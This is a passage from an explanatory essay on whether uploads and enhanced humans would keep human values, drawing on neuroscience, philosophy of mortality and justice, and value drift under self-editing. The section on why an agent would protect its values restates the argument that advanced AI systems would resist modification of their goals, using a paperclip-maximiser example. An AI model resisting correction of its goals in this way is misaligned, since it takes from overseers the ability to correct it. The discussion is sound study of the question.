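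The division has at least one prominent supporter, a researcher who proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, this researcher calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis of the literature.

Both parts are inside the skull, so an upload that copied the whole brain would include a person's drives as well as everything the person had learned from them. A partial copy might not. SelfAwarePatterns suggests that engineers could replace the lower brainstem and the cerebellum, because they mostly run the body, which would leave fewer than 25 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons to copy. Byrnes would probably agree about most of the cerebellum, but replacing part of the brainstem could remove some of the reasons the person cared about anything.

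### From another person's face to a reward

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes how the steering part could make news of a friend losing her job painful without access to that idea. Suppose Ana sees her friend Ben crying at a bus stop.

1. Crude detectors in Ana's brainstem respond to a human face, voice or way of walking. They switch on a signal in her steering part that means she is thinking of another person. Ben need not be there. Her learning part contains predictors, small groups of neurons that learn to anticipate the steering part's reactions, and they can switch on the same signal when someone mentions him. This is also how a person who fears spiders comes to shudder on hearing that there is one behind the sofa.
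2. For a fraction of a second, the signal turns Ana's attention away from her own body. Her cortex has a model of bodily feelings that normally has to match her own heart and gut. Now nothing holds it to them, so it settles on the feeling that best fits what she is looking at, which is Ben's distress.
3. Another predictor has spent Ana's life learning which patterns in that model go with her own pleasure and displeasure. It recognises the pattern and reports displeasure. Because the signal from the first step is on, her steering part treats the displeasure as Ben's. The predictor learns only while she is attending to her own body, so it does not unlearn the connection when she turns out to be fine.
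4. Her steering part converts Ben's displeasure into a reward or punishment for her. How strong it is, and which of the two it is, depends on how important the encounter feels and on whether she regards him as a friend or an enemy.

Byrnes draws the last step as a circuit, but a simplified version is a multiplication:

reward = importance × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. If Ben is a friend, his apparent pleasure is −5 and the importance is 2, Ana gets a punishment of −10 and wants to help him. If he is an enemy, she gets a reward of 10 and enjoys the sight. If he is a friend but she barely notices the encounter, with an importance of 0.2, the punishment is only −1 and she may walk on.

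In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's effects into four kinds, depending on whom Ana is dealing with and whether that person is thinking about her.

| | The other person is not thinking about Ana | The other person is thinking about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward:** she wants the friend to be happy | **Approval Reward:** she wants the friend to be pleased with her |
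| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward:** she wants the enemy to suffer | **Provocation Reward:** she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes says he is very sure of the detectors and predictors, fairly confident in his account of how the brain reads other people's feelings, and regards the particular circuits as speculative. Nobody has yet found the neurons that distinguish friends from enemies, which he expects to be in the hypothalamus. Rats will free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly towards it, as the multiplication predicts, but he concedes that they might do so because they find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

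The proposal gives the body a limited role. Ana can recognise Ben's distress only because her predictor has learned from her own distress. On this account, a brain that had grown up without feelings could not recognise other people's in this way, but an upload of an adult would start with a predictor that already worked.

### How sympathy and approval become values

According to *Social drives 1*, a pang at a bus stop becomes a value only through learning. Thoughts that were active just before a reward become appealing in themselves, so after many such moments Ana wants Ben to be happy, not merely to escape her own discomfort. She may then come to want less suffering in general. Byrnes thinks people reason about morality largely by considering ideas and noticing which seem good, and that ideas like reducing suffering seem good largely because of Sympathy Reward.

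This works only if Ana's belief that Ben is unhappy is enough to set off the punishment. Otherwise she could avoid it by shutting her eyes. But Byrnes points out that a drive that makes others' suffering unpleasant also rewards people for ignoring it, or for persuading themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant or is doing fine. He thinks one reason people don't always do this is that they like to see themselves as compassionate, a motive tied to approval.

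The same circuit can also produce Approval Reward. When Ben looks up and meets Ana's eye, her circuit responds strongly, and he is thinking about her at that moment. If he is glad to see her, she is rewarded for his being pleased with her in particular. Since people often catch each other's attention like this, she learns to want her friends and the people she admires to think well of her. Byrnes suggests that people differ in how much they want this, relative to how much compassion they feel, partly because some react mainly to eye contact while others also notice people who are not looking at them.

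Norms follow from this. If Ana's friends admire honesty, she earns their approval by being honest and by criticising liars. She will not adopt just anyone's norms, though. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* makes a related argument about whole societies, that approval and disapproval have spread norms since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment.

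Thoughts can also produce rewards, so Ana can feel a little pride by imagining how a friend would approve if he could see her now. Byrnes suspects that most people do this thousands of times a day without noticing. Eventually Ana thinks of herself as an honest person, and the thought of lying bothers her even if nobody would find out.

Approval also limits what people do out of sympathy. Someone who wanted only to relieve unhappiness might slip an antidepressant into a gloomy friend's drink. Most people would be ashamed to do this, and Byrnes attributes their reluctance, along with much of their respect for other people's wishes, to Approval Reward.

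This helps explain why the woman keeps her religious fast, which the equation for hunger could not. She may find it rewarding to imagine how God or her dead grandmother would regard her. That reward requires neither food nor a living audience, so her faith can last even when it otherwise brings her only hardship. The explanation is weak, however, because almost anything a person does would please some imagined admirer. Unless researchers can measure the reward directly, it will be hard to find behaviour that Approval Reward could not explain.

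### If a drive stops after the values have formed

Suppose engineers upload Ana at forty and accidentally leave out the circuit for sympathy and approval. She keeps everything she has learned, including from decades of caring about Ben. Would she still care about him?

Byrnes's theory implies that she would not, at least not for long. According to *Social drives 1*, a desire lasts only while it reflects a real pattern in the brain's rewards, and the brain promptly unlearns it otherwise. Ana would visit Ben in the first week, find that his happiness did nothing for her, and visit less. Byrnes makes a similar point about upbringing in *Two paths forward*, the twelfth part of his series. Parents often succeed in shaping a child's behaviour while the child lives with them, but children who grow up and move to a distant city often find that other habits and beliefs suit them better.

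In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope gave a different account, called shard theory. They too think that most of the brain learns from scratch and that innate rewards train it. But in their view a reward strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before, and is not itself what the person is trying to get. When a baby drinks juice and likes it, the reward strengthens the baby's tendency to reach for juice when a cup is in sight. Turner and Pope call a learned influence of this kind a shard. As the child's understanding grows, its shards begin to affect its plans. Each shard makes the child more likely to choose plans that lead to the thing the shard concerns, such as juice or a friend's company. An adult's values are made of many shards, active in different situations.

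A person with such values also has a reason to protect them. Someone who loves their family may refuse to try heroin because they foresee that it would make them care less, even though they expect it to be intensely rewarding. So Ana would still want Ben to be well when she learned about the engineers' mistake. She would see that her concern for him was likely to fade, count that as a harm to him, and ask the engineers to restore the circuit.

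Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, puts even less weight on the innate drives. He argues that what people call their values are largely concepts, such as justice or loyalty, that they learn through language and from the people around them. These concepts are only loosely connected to innate rewards such as hunger and pain. This suggests that Ana's values would depend more on whom she talked to after the upload than on which circuits she had kept. The view explains the content of values well, since nobody is born with a view on justice. But the sociopaths in Byrnes's argument learned the same words from the same culture, so if Byrnes describes them correctly, a person can learn what justice is through language without coming to want it.

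Part of the disagreement between Byrnes and shard theory comes down to how the brain learns. Here are two simple rules for how much an experience strengthens a tendency, where α is the speed of learning:

change = α × reward

change = α × (reward − expected reward)

When the circuit goes silent, Ana's reward for visiting Ben is zero. The rule without an expectation then leaves her concern unchanged, while the rule with an expectation wears it down, just as it would make an upload with frozen signals lose its learned wants. Dopamine neurons fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive, which favours Byrnes because it suggests that the brain uses something like the rule with an expectation. However, the evidence comes mostly from animals working for food and drink, and nobody knows whether a promise or a forty-year friendship fades in the same way as a taste for juice.

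The two sides may also be closer than they look. Shard theory allows that experience can weaken a value, and Byrnes accepts that people who grow up in radically different cultures end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. He suggests that innate temperament might win out only if they had unlimited time. He adds that an AI might make its early desires permanent before it could unlearn them, because code is easier to alter than a brain. The same would apply to an upload. If Ana noticed the loss early and had access to her own code, she could switch off the learning that was weakening her concern for Ben, though she would also lose some of her ability to change her mind. If she ran a thousand times faster than a human brain and noticed nothing, even a very slow decline could be complete within weeks.

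### Predictions for the four cases

Supporters of this view are most confident about an upload with a simulated body. It has the person's s and receives nearly the same x as the person would have, so its values should start out the same and change about as much as people's ordinarily do. Unlike Man and Damasio, supporters don't think the simulated body has to be in real danger, because they hold that a hunger signal reaching the brain has the same effect whether or not anything could starve.

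With body signals held constant, x is no longer the same, so the copying argument alone gives no prediction. Under Byrnes's theory, the reward in the homeostatic equation vanishes when the signals stop varying, but Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward continue, because they come from seeing, hearing and thinking about people, which Ana can still do. She might lose interest in dinner and still care about Ben.

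In Byrnes's account, however, an encounter registers as important through a brief jump in physiological arousal, which a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem controls. He suspects that sociopaths care little about others because their arousal is low. Ana's concern for Ben should survive if the designers froze only the signals from her organs, but if they also held her arousal at a pleasantly calm level, they might make her indifferent to him without changing anything she had learned.

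An upload with no body signals could still care about people if it could perceive them and the copy included the steering part. Its sympathy might become less accurate, because its predictor of other people's feelings learned from the upload's own bodily feelings, and without them nothing would keep it calibrated. If the copy lacked the steering part, Byrnes's theory implies that the upload's values would fade, while shard theory gives more reason to expect them to last, especially if the upload knew what was happening.

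If Ana were enhanced, she would keep her own brain and therefore her drives, unless the treatment altered her hypothalamus or brainstem. She could feel sympathy for Ben without needing him. But Byrnes also thinks that encounters feel important partly because the other person could greatly affect one's life. If nobody could help or harm Ana any more, other people might seem less important to her, and her sympathy and wish for approval would then shrink too. Byrnes has argued both that Approval Reward would survive such an imbalance of power and that it would not.

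## The view that values answer to mortality, need and dependence

Some philosophers think much of what people value depends on their being vulnerable. On this view, people are brave, fair and loyal because they can die, run short of things and come to harm without one another, and a being who faced none of these dangers would have less reason to be any of the three. Similarly, a mother who sits up every night with a sick baby stops once the baby is well because she no longer has a reason to do it, though she loves the child as much as before.

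The first section called this circumstantial dependence, and it could affect even a perfect copy of a brain.

The arguments about death mostly come from a debate over whether immortality would be worth having. Whether an immortal would keep human values is a different question, but the two overlap a good deal.

### Elina Makropulos

The English philosopher Bernard Williams began the modern debate in 1973 with an essay about a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has been 42 for three hundred years, thanks to an elixir that her father, a court physician, tried on her. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

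Williams explains her condition through what he calls categorical desires. Most people want dinner tonight only on the assumption that they will be alive tonight. But someone who wants to finish a novel, or to see a daughter grow up, has a reason to stay alive in order to do it, and this makes the desire categorical. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A life is worth living, for the person living it, only while that person has categorical desires.
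2. A person with a settled character has a limited stock of these desires, and an endless life would use them up.
3. A person whose character kept changing could acquire new ones, but would have no reason now to look forward to a life spent on what would seem like a stranger's projects.
4. Therefore nobody has good reason to want an endless life.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that the desires would run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and may never finish or tire of learning. Love and friendship may be inexhaustible too. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises a 1994 reply by the American philosopher John Martin Fischer, who distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can do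 it has no need to climb it again. But people can keep enjoying good food, music and sex if they leave suitable gaps. A favourite dish would be tiresome every night but might be welcome once a month for thousands of years.

Forgetting would also help an immortal avoid boredom. In *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel borrows a story about ornamental carp whose memories are so short that their small pool seems new each time they swim around it. An immortal with a bad enough memory could even meet an old friend as if for the first time. Few people would want to forget that much, but many enjoy rereading a novel after twenty years because they have forgotten most of it. An upload with perfect recall might therefore tire of things sooner, even though perfect recall sounds like one of the benefits of being uploaded.

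Williams's point about changing characters is also a weaker argument against wanting a long life than it looks. Most people of twenty would like to reach seventy, although they know they will care about different things by then. But the point matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that an upload's values will last, because if Williams is right, a very long life either wears out a person's values or replaces them. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through Elina's three hundred years in less than four months.

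Elina is fictional, and Williams may have misread her trouble. She has outlived everyone she loved and has had to hide who she is, which would make most people cold long before they ran out of things to do.

### Scheffler on having enough time

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, expresses qualified sympathy for Williams in *Fear, Death, and Confidence*. He thinks it reasonable to fear death, yet he also thinks that we need to die if we are to stay confident that our activities are worthwhile. His argument doesn't depend on boredom:

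1. To value something is more than to think it good. It involves giving it time and care ahead of other good things.
2. People have to set such priorities because their time is limited, so that whatever they choose costs them something else.
3. An immortal would have unlimited time.
4. Therefore an immortal would not value things in the way that we do.

Scheffler adds that we understand our lives as a series of stages, such as childhood and old age, each with its own tasks, and that these stages make sense only in a life of roughly known length. He also argues that we value health and safety because we can die. The Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares his idea with the political philosopher John Rawls's claim that questions of justice arise only where goods are moderately scarce. For Scheffler, questions of value arise only when time is moderately scarce.

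One reply is that an immortal would still lose some opportunities for good. A mother who will live ten thousand years has only one chance to see her daughter's first school play. Scarcity also seems better at explaining why people rank the things they value than why they value them at all. Someone with a free afternoon and nothing else to do can still love the music she is listening to.

The strength of Scheffler's argument also depends on what "immortal" means. John Danaher, who explained it for IEET, a think tank sympathetic to human enhancement, complains that people in this debate talk past one another because they have different kinds of immortality in mind. The argument works best against a life that could not end, which neither an upload nor an enhanced person would have.

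Scheffler makes another claim that may matter more for uploads. He thinks our confidence in our values depends far more on other people surviving us than on our own survival. Suppose you knew that you would live to a normal old age, but that a collision would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in their work, especially work like cancer research that might take generations to succeed. If he is right, an upload who lived on after humanity had died out would be much worse off than one who lived equally long among other people.

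### Courage and love among immortals

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who studied with Williams, made the boldest claim about particular values in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994). Developing an idea from the Roman poet Lucretius, who compared life to a banquet that ought to end, she argued along these lines:

1. Courage is a way of acting in the face of death, and moderation is the control of appetites that can make people ill and kill them.
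2. Justice and generosity concern the sharing of food and other things that people need to live, while parents and cities matter so much because people could not survive without them.
3. People also pursue many activities intensely because they know that they cannot repeat them indefinitely.
4. Therefore the end of death would bring about "the death of value as we know it".

Homer's gods were her example of what would be left without mortality and need. Nobody on Olympus needs a parent or a city, and relationships there have an "optional, playful character". But Homer also gives some support to the opposite view. The goddess Thetis, who cannot die, mourns for her mortal son Achilles while he is still alive, and her grief is serious. An immortal might therefore love seriously as long as the people she loved could die.

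Fischer answered Nussbaum in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* (1999), arguing that immortals' values might be recognisably like ours. He pointed out that people who could not die could still show courage when facing horrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from those they love. Their children would still need protection from injury and psychological damage. They would have to work at their marriages, perhaps harder than we do, because the misery after a failed one could last indefinitely. Fischer didn't claim to have settled the matter.

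Nussbaum had left room for this reply in an earlier book. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her as writing that courage requires the risk of death "or of serious damage". But nearly everything Fischer puts in place of death is a kind of suffering, so his reply works for an immortal who can be in agony or lose a husband. Anyone who set out to abolish death would probably want to abolish agony too, and if they succeeded, much of his reply would no longer apply.

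Nussbaum has since changed her mind. *Long Long Lives*, her announcement of a lecture at the University of Chicago, describes the arguments of both Williams and "Younger Martha" (herself in 1994) as flawed. She now prefers a different argument from Lucretius, which she says applies to very long lives as well as endless ones. This is probably his argument that if people kept being born and nobody died, the world would become too crowded to live in. Fischer had replied to it in 1999 that people might settle other planets. Uploads would need hardware and electricity rather than farmland. In any case, overcrowding would be a reason for people to die, but it would not make those who stayed alive any less brave or loving.

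### Uploads can still die

These arguments about death may not matter if uploads are mortal. Linssen and Lemmens (2016) argue in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that they would be. An upload could survive a computer failure by running on another computer, but it would die if its data were lost for good. Anyone with access to the system could erase or alter the upload. It might have no control over the hardware it ran on, which an economic crisis, a war or a hostile government could threaten. Carboncopies, which is more hopeful that uploading would relieve the fear of death, also lists malware and inadequate backups among the dangers.

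Backups would make death a matter of degree. An upload restored from yesterday's copy would lose a day, while one restored from a ten-year-old copy would lose ten years of memories, including those of any friends it had made since. Linssen and Lemmens doubt that smaller risks would bring much peace of mind. They quote the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought that an accident that took 900 years of life from someone would be more threatening than one that took 90. They also expect people to get used to each new level of safety and demand a higher one.

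Their evidence about how people feel is thin because it comes from experiments with reminders of death and a few virtual reality studies. In one virtual reality study, researchers told participants that a university would store an avatar made in their likeness for future generations. When the participants learned this was untrue, they became so angry that the researchers abandoned the study. Their anger suggests that people want something of themselves to last, but it doesn't suggest that an upload with good backups would be afraid.

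The objection works well against Nussbaum's argument about courage, because an upload that could be deleted would have something to be brave about. It works less well against Scheffler. If an upload faces the same small chance p of permanent deletion every year, then

chance of surviving t years = (1 − p)ᵗ

expected remaining life ≈ 1/p years

If p is one in 10,000, the upload can expect to live for about 10,000 years and has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next eighty. If it is still running after 5,000 years, it can expect another 10,000. It will almost certainly die eventually, but it will never be old or have reason to feel that time is getting short. Its life therefore contains danger but lacks the stages that Scheffler thinks give a life its shape.

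Uploads could also be poor. If an upload could not pay for computing time, its owner might run it slowly, or pause it for years while its friends grew old. Unless everyone else were uploaded too, it would also be bereaved many times. In these respects an upload might be more dependent on others than any adult alive today.

### Justice towards people who cannot hit back

An enhanced person is in the opposite position, since she may not need anyone. The Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed something close to her case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He used "justice" mainly to mean respect for property and promises. Hume thought people invented the rules of justice because they were useful, and that the rules were useful only under certain conditions, which Rawls later named the circumstances of justice.

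Goods have to be scarce, but not desperately so. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother to divide it up, and in a famine or a shipwreck people ignore property to stay alive. People also have to be generous only up to a point, because perfectly generous people would share without rules. Finally, they must be able to affect one another. Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He concluded that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. In steps:

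1. The rules of justice bind people because everyone gains when everyone keeps them.
2. A person gains from others' restraint only if those others could otherwise do her harm or withhold something she needs.
3. Creatures who are too weak to resist can do neither.
4. Therefore we owe such creatures kindness, but not justice.

An enhanced person might stand in the same relation to ordinary people as we do to the creatures. If she wanted to build in a valley where a few hundred families live, and were as kind as Hume assumes, she would not hurt them. She might move them to better houses, but she would not ask their permission, and if they refused to go, she would move them anyway. They would be comfortable only as long as she kept feeling kind. She would be acting like the person in the previous section who, moved by sympathy alone, would slip an antidepressant into a gloomy friend's drink.

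Even the expectation of kindness may be too optimistic. Hume observed that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to abandon "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The comparison isn't exact, because the colonists wanted land, and someone without needs might want less from other people. But it is a real case in which one group gained great power over another and did not treat them gently.

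Hume was explaining why people have rules of justice, but he did not think they keep them only for gain. He considered a "sensible knave", who is honest in general but cheats whenever he can do it safely. Hume admitted that he might have no argument to convince such a man, but answered that honest people feel a revulsion at treachery and would lose their peace of mind if they committed it. An enhanced person could cheat safely almost every time. If she grew up among equals and came to love fairness for its own sake, she might still feel that revulsion once she had nothing to fear. It is harder to see why her children would feel it if they had never met anyone who could stand up to them.

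Many philosophers think Hume was wrong about the weak creatures. Nussbaum objects in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that if we owe justice only to those who are roughly our equals in power, we owe none to people with severe mental disabilities. Most of us believe it would be unjust, not just unkind, to take such a person's house. The environmental ethicist Ronald Sandler similarly says in Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* that enhanced people would still be obliged to care about him. Hillary Rosner, the journalist who interviewed him, found this hard to dispute but found it even harder to believe that they would care. Both may be right, because Sandler is talking about what enhanced people ought to do and Rosner about what they would do. Studies of people who gain power or lose contact with others bear only on the second question.

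### MacIntyre on admitting that we need help

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher who drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, thought that most moral philosophers had overlooked how helpless people are. They wrote as though the typical person were a healthy adult, and the sick and disabled were somebody else. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) he argued:

1. Everyone begins life unable to survive alone, and most people are helpless again at times through injury, illness or old age.
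2. Nobody learns to think well about how to live without years of care from people who cannot know whether they will get anything back.
3. A community can provide this care only if its members give according to need, and accept help without resenting it.
4. Therefore a good human life requires what he called the virtues of acknowledged dependence, such as generosity without close calculation and gratitude that does not feel like a burden.

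MacIntyre contrasts these virtues with Aristotle's portrait of the great-souled man, who is ashamed to need anything and likes to remember the favours he has done and forget the ones he has received. An enhanced person might plausibly become like him. She has received years of care, but if she will never be ill or old, she can leave the network of care without suffering for it.

Two parts of MacIntyre's account would still apply to her. She would still have reason to be grateful to her parents, because no enhancement can change the fact that they looked after her. MacIntyre also thinks that we rely on friends and colleagues to notice when we are deceiving ourselves. A far more able person could deceive herself in far more sophisticated ways, and would need critics as much as anyone. But she would have to admit that she needed them, and find some who could follow her reasoning.

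### When nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which technology has reached its limits, nobody has to die or be poor, and people can alter their own minds. He calls this a solved world and asks what its inhabitants would do all day.

They would have no need to work. Bostrom thinks they would also lose the practical reasons for most of what people do in their free time, because those activities usually serve some further purpose that technology could achieve without them. People go running to stay fit, but a pill could make them just as fit. They study to learn things that a machine could put straight into their heads. Parents spend much of their time on tasks that a robot might do better. Even boredom would not serve as a warning, since anyone could have it removed.

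Bostrom answers that much would remain. People could still enjoy themselves, and their experiences could have depth and beauty as well as pleasure. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves goals, as golfers do when they choose to get the ball into the hole with clubs rather than carry it there. He also thinks some purposes would survive because other people or traditions call for a particular person's own effort. For example, a daughter who has promised her father to look after his garden herself would have to do the work herself, even if a machine could do it.

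A woman who keeps a religious fast has this last kind of purpose. She would still have something to do in a solved world, because no robot can fast for her. But suppose she has been enhanced and no longer gets hungry. Going without food until sunset is now no hardship, and if the hardship was part of the point, she is no longer really fasting. She could have her hunger switched back on for the month. That hunger would be strange because she could end it at any moment, although people who fast today with a full refrigerator are in much the same position.

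Bostrom's book is a work of philosophy and offers no evidence that people would be content with such purposes. It does show that a life without need does not have to be empty, but it leaves open whether a game like golf can matter to someone as much as keeping her children alive.

### Which values would lose their occasion

Some values depend on need much more than others do.

| Value | What gives people occasion for it | In a life without death, need or dependence |
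|---|---|---|
| Thrift | Scarcity | None left |
| Moderation | Excess that does harm | Little left |
| Courage | Danger of death, pain or loss | Some left, unless pain and loss have also gone |
| Respect for property | Scarce goods, and people who can help or harm one another | Little left towards people who cannot resist |
| Gratitude | Help that a person needed | Old debts left, few new ones |
| Honesty | People who rely on what others tell them | Mostly left |
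| Kindness | Others whose lives can go better or worse | Left |
| Curiosity | Something not yet known | Left |

Kindness depends less on physical need and danger than it may seem to, given how much of it consists of feeding, nursing and consoling people. Well-fed people who are in no danger can still be lonely or embarrassed, and others can still be kind to them. Kindness also takes a motive, such as the innate social drives that Byrnes describes, because having an occasion for kindness does not make anyone kind.

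A value can also outlast the situations that call for it. A soldier who has spent thirty years at peace may still admire courage and raise his children to admire it. That admiration would probably fade over generations rather than within one life, as fewer people saw anyone being brave.

A deeper difficulty for this view is that values are what people care about for their own sake, while the clearest examples of caring that depends on need involve caring about something as a means. Hardly anyone, for example, loves thrift for itself. Rosner wonders why people who did not breathe through lungs would care about air pollution, and Sandler replies that environmental concern would then have to rest much more on duties to nature for its own sake. Someone who stopped caring about clean air on losing her lungs would not have lost a value, because she had only cared about clean air for the sake of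 her lungs.

So the view needs examples of things that people love for themselves and would stop loving if need disappeared. Love between parents and children is the obvious example, but parents usually go on loving children who are forty, healthy and richer than they are, and the children go on loving parents whose help they no longer need. Defenders can answer that these families remember needing one another and know that they may do so again. Since this is true of every family so far, the example can't settle whether such love depends on need.

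### Expectations for the four cases

On this view, the enhanced person is the most likely to lose some of her values, though the other two views imply that she is among the most likely to keep them. Nobody can harm her, and she doesn't need anyone's help. Hume would therefore expect her to give up justice towards ordinary people before she gave up kindness, and MacIntyre would expect her to forget what she owes others. If there were many enhanced people of similar strength, they would still have reason to be just to one another.

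An upload with a simulated body would keep more of its reasons for holding human values, provided it could be deleted, run short of computing power and lose people it loved. It would also depend on whoever ran the hardware. In Hume's story it would be one of the weak creatures, and the people who could switch it off would have to decide whether they owed it justice or only gentle treatment.

On this view, holding an upload's body signals constant matters because of how it changes the upload's situation. The upload would no longer feel hunger or bodily pain, so it would lose some of the suffering on which Fischer's defence of courage relies, but it could still suffer disgrace and bereavement. Removing the signals altogether should make little further difference, whereas on Damasio's view the loss of all bodily feeling should be the most damaging of the four changes.

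If this view is right, the change in values should be slow in every case and reversible without any repair to the brain. An enhanced person who had grown careless of others might become vulnerable again. If her concern for fairness returned as she learned to rely on her neighbours, that would be good evidence that it had depended on her situation.

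## The view that self-editing and competition would change values anyway

People who hold the fourth view can accept the copying argument, which says that Ana would wake up as an upload with every value she had the day before. They worry about the years that follow, when she could alter her own drives and would compete for work with other uploads who could alter theirs. Humans have never been able to change their own drives much, or to copy themselves at all. On this view, those limits have helped to keep human values human, and uploading would remove them even if it reproduced the body perfectly.

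Self-editing could change what Ana cares about. Even if no individual upload's values changed, competition could change what most uploads care about, because uploads with profitable values would make more copies of themselves.

### Upgrading a brain whose parts depend on one another

In an essay on human enhancement, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that evolution has fitted each part of the brain to the other parts as they now are. Natural selection has tested brains over thousands of generations, but only within a narrow range of sizes and chemical levels. He took psychosis as a sign of how narrow that range is, because a chemical imbalance too subtle for researchers to identify can convince an ordinary young man that everyone around him is in a conspiracy.

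Yudkowsky's main example was Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome have intellectual disabilities, but they talk fluently, love company and lack the usual fear of strangers. In the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's explanation, which Yudkowsky drew on, the back of these children's cortex is unusually small while the front is of normal size. Signals from the front, including those that direct attention to people, therefore have more influence than usual, which strengthens the wish for company. An engineer who enlarged the frontal cortex to make someone cleverer might also change whom that person trusted, without altering anything the engineer thought of as a value.

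Deacon's explanation is a hypothesis, and the missing genes may affect sociability in some other way. But the syndrome shows that one biological change can alter both intelligence and friendliness.

Yudkowsky expected the risks to accumulate. Suppose each upgrade has a 95% chance of leaving a person's values intact, whatever happened with the others. The chance that n upgrades all do so is

0.95ⁿ

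which is 60% after ten upgrades and 36% after twenty. On his argument even this is too optimistic, because every upgrade takes the brain further from anything evolution has tested, so the later ones should be riskier.

He also thought that people might not notice if their goals shifted gradually. A reader of the essay described a mild case in which an antidepressant improved the reader's mood and energy but also led to a lot of pointless arguments. The reader thought a less introspective person would have missed this side effect.

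Some upgrades may be safer than Yudkowsky feared. As humans evolved, babies' heads had to stay small enough for birth, and brains could use only as much energy as food supplied. Neither limit applies to an upload, which could also go back to a backup if an upgrade went wrong. But Yudkowsky warned that some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear, so the hundred paranoid uploads he later imagined would have to decide how long to watch the one they had altered.

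He still wrote that he would take high-fidelity uploads if he could get them. But he feared that the research would first produce AI loosely modelled on the brain, without a human upbringing or human emotions.

### Why an agent would protect its values

Someone who values kindness has a reason not to edit it away. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it with the stock example of a machine that wants only to make paperclips. If the machine stopped wanting paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so by default it will resist the change. An agent of this kind edits itself only if

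U(future with the edit) > U(future without it)

where U measures how well a future satisfies the values the agent has now. Ana would therefore refuse to delete her concern for Ben, as shard theory also predicts. An agent that judged futures by how content it would be in them would do the opposite, and make itself delighted with whatever happened.

The inequality can also favour an edit, and Omohundro discusses exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals. Suppose Ana pays for Ben's computing time and would earn more if she spent less of the day thinking about him. She can afford to run him for ten years if her concern stays as it is, or for twenty if she dulls it slightly. By her present values she should dull it, provided she would keep paying. Blackmail could give her a similar reason, since nobody would gain by threatening Ben if she had visibly stopped caring about him.

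The argument also assumes that an agent has one settled set of goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that living things have no one overriding goal, because evolution gave them a great many separate mechanisms for judging what is good for them. Ana wants to help Ben, to be admired, to finish her work and to sleep. If she mostly wants admiration on the day she edits her values, she may weaken any other desires that get in its way.

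### One small change at a time

An agent that would refuse a large change to its values may still accept many small ones. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of Gandhi refusing a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be one of the gentlest people alive and could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and decides to take five such pills and then stop. But after five pills he is only a 95% pacifist and would be comfortable at 90%, so he may not stop as planned.

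If each version of Gandhi accepts a loss of up to 5 points, and compares the next version only with himself, then after n rounds

pacifism = 100 − 5n

and nothing is left after twenty rounds. If every version had to satisfy the original Gandhi, his pacifism would never fall below 95. Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to bind himself in advance, for example by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill.

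That works only if he sees the danger before the first pill. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* describes an agent that doesn't foresee that one change will make its next version more willing to change further. Ana might turn down her anxiety so she can sleep, and then be less anxious about editing herself.

Small errors in self-editing change a person's values much more if they all push in the same direction. Suppose that each edit accidentally shifts her concern for others by 0.1 points, too little for her to notice. If the shifts are as likely to be upwards as downwards, they mostly cancel out, and after n edits she will typically have moved about 0.1 × √n points. Moving 10 points would then take about 10,000 edits, compared with 100 if every shift is downwards.

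The wish to feel better could give self-editing a direction. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) describes a hypothetical person who has a bad day and edits their brain to feel slightly happier all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing than before, so they edit again, and may end up perfectly satisfied and doing almost nothing.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggests what he calls a safety pact, in which an upload gives people it trusts, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse any changes it would not have approved of beforehand. They would compare the upload with its original self, a comparison Gandhi failed to make. This should catch gradual drift, because a copy saved at the start would see all the small steps at once. But the copy might struggle to judge a mind much cleverer than itself.

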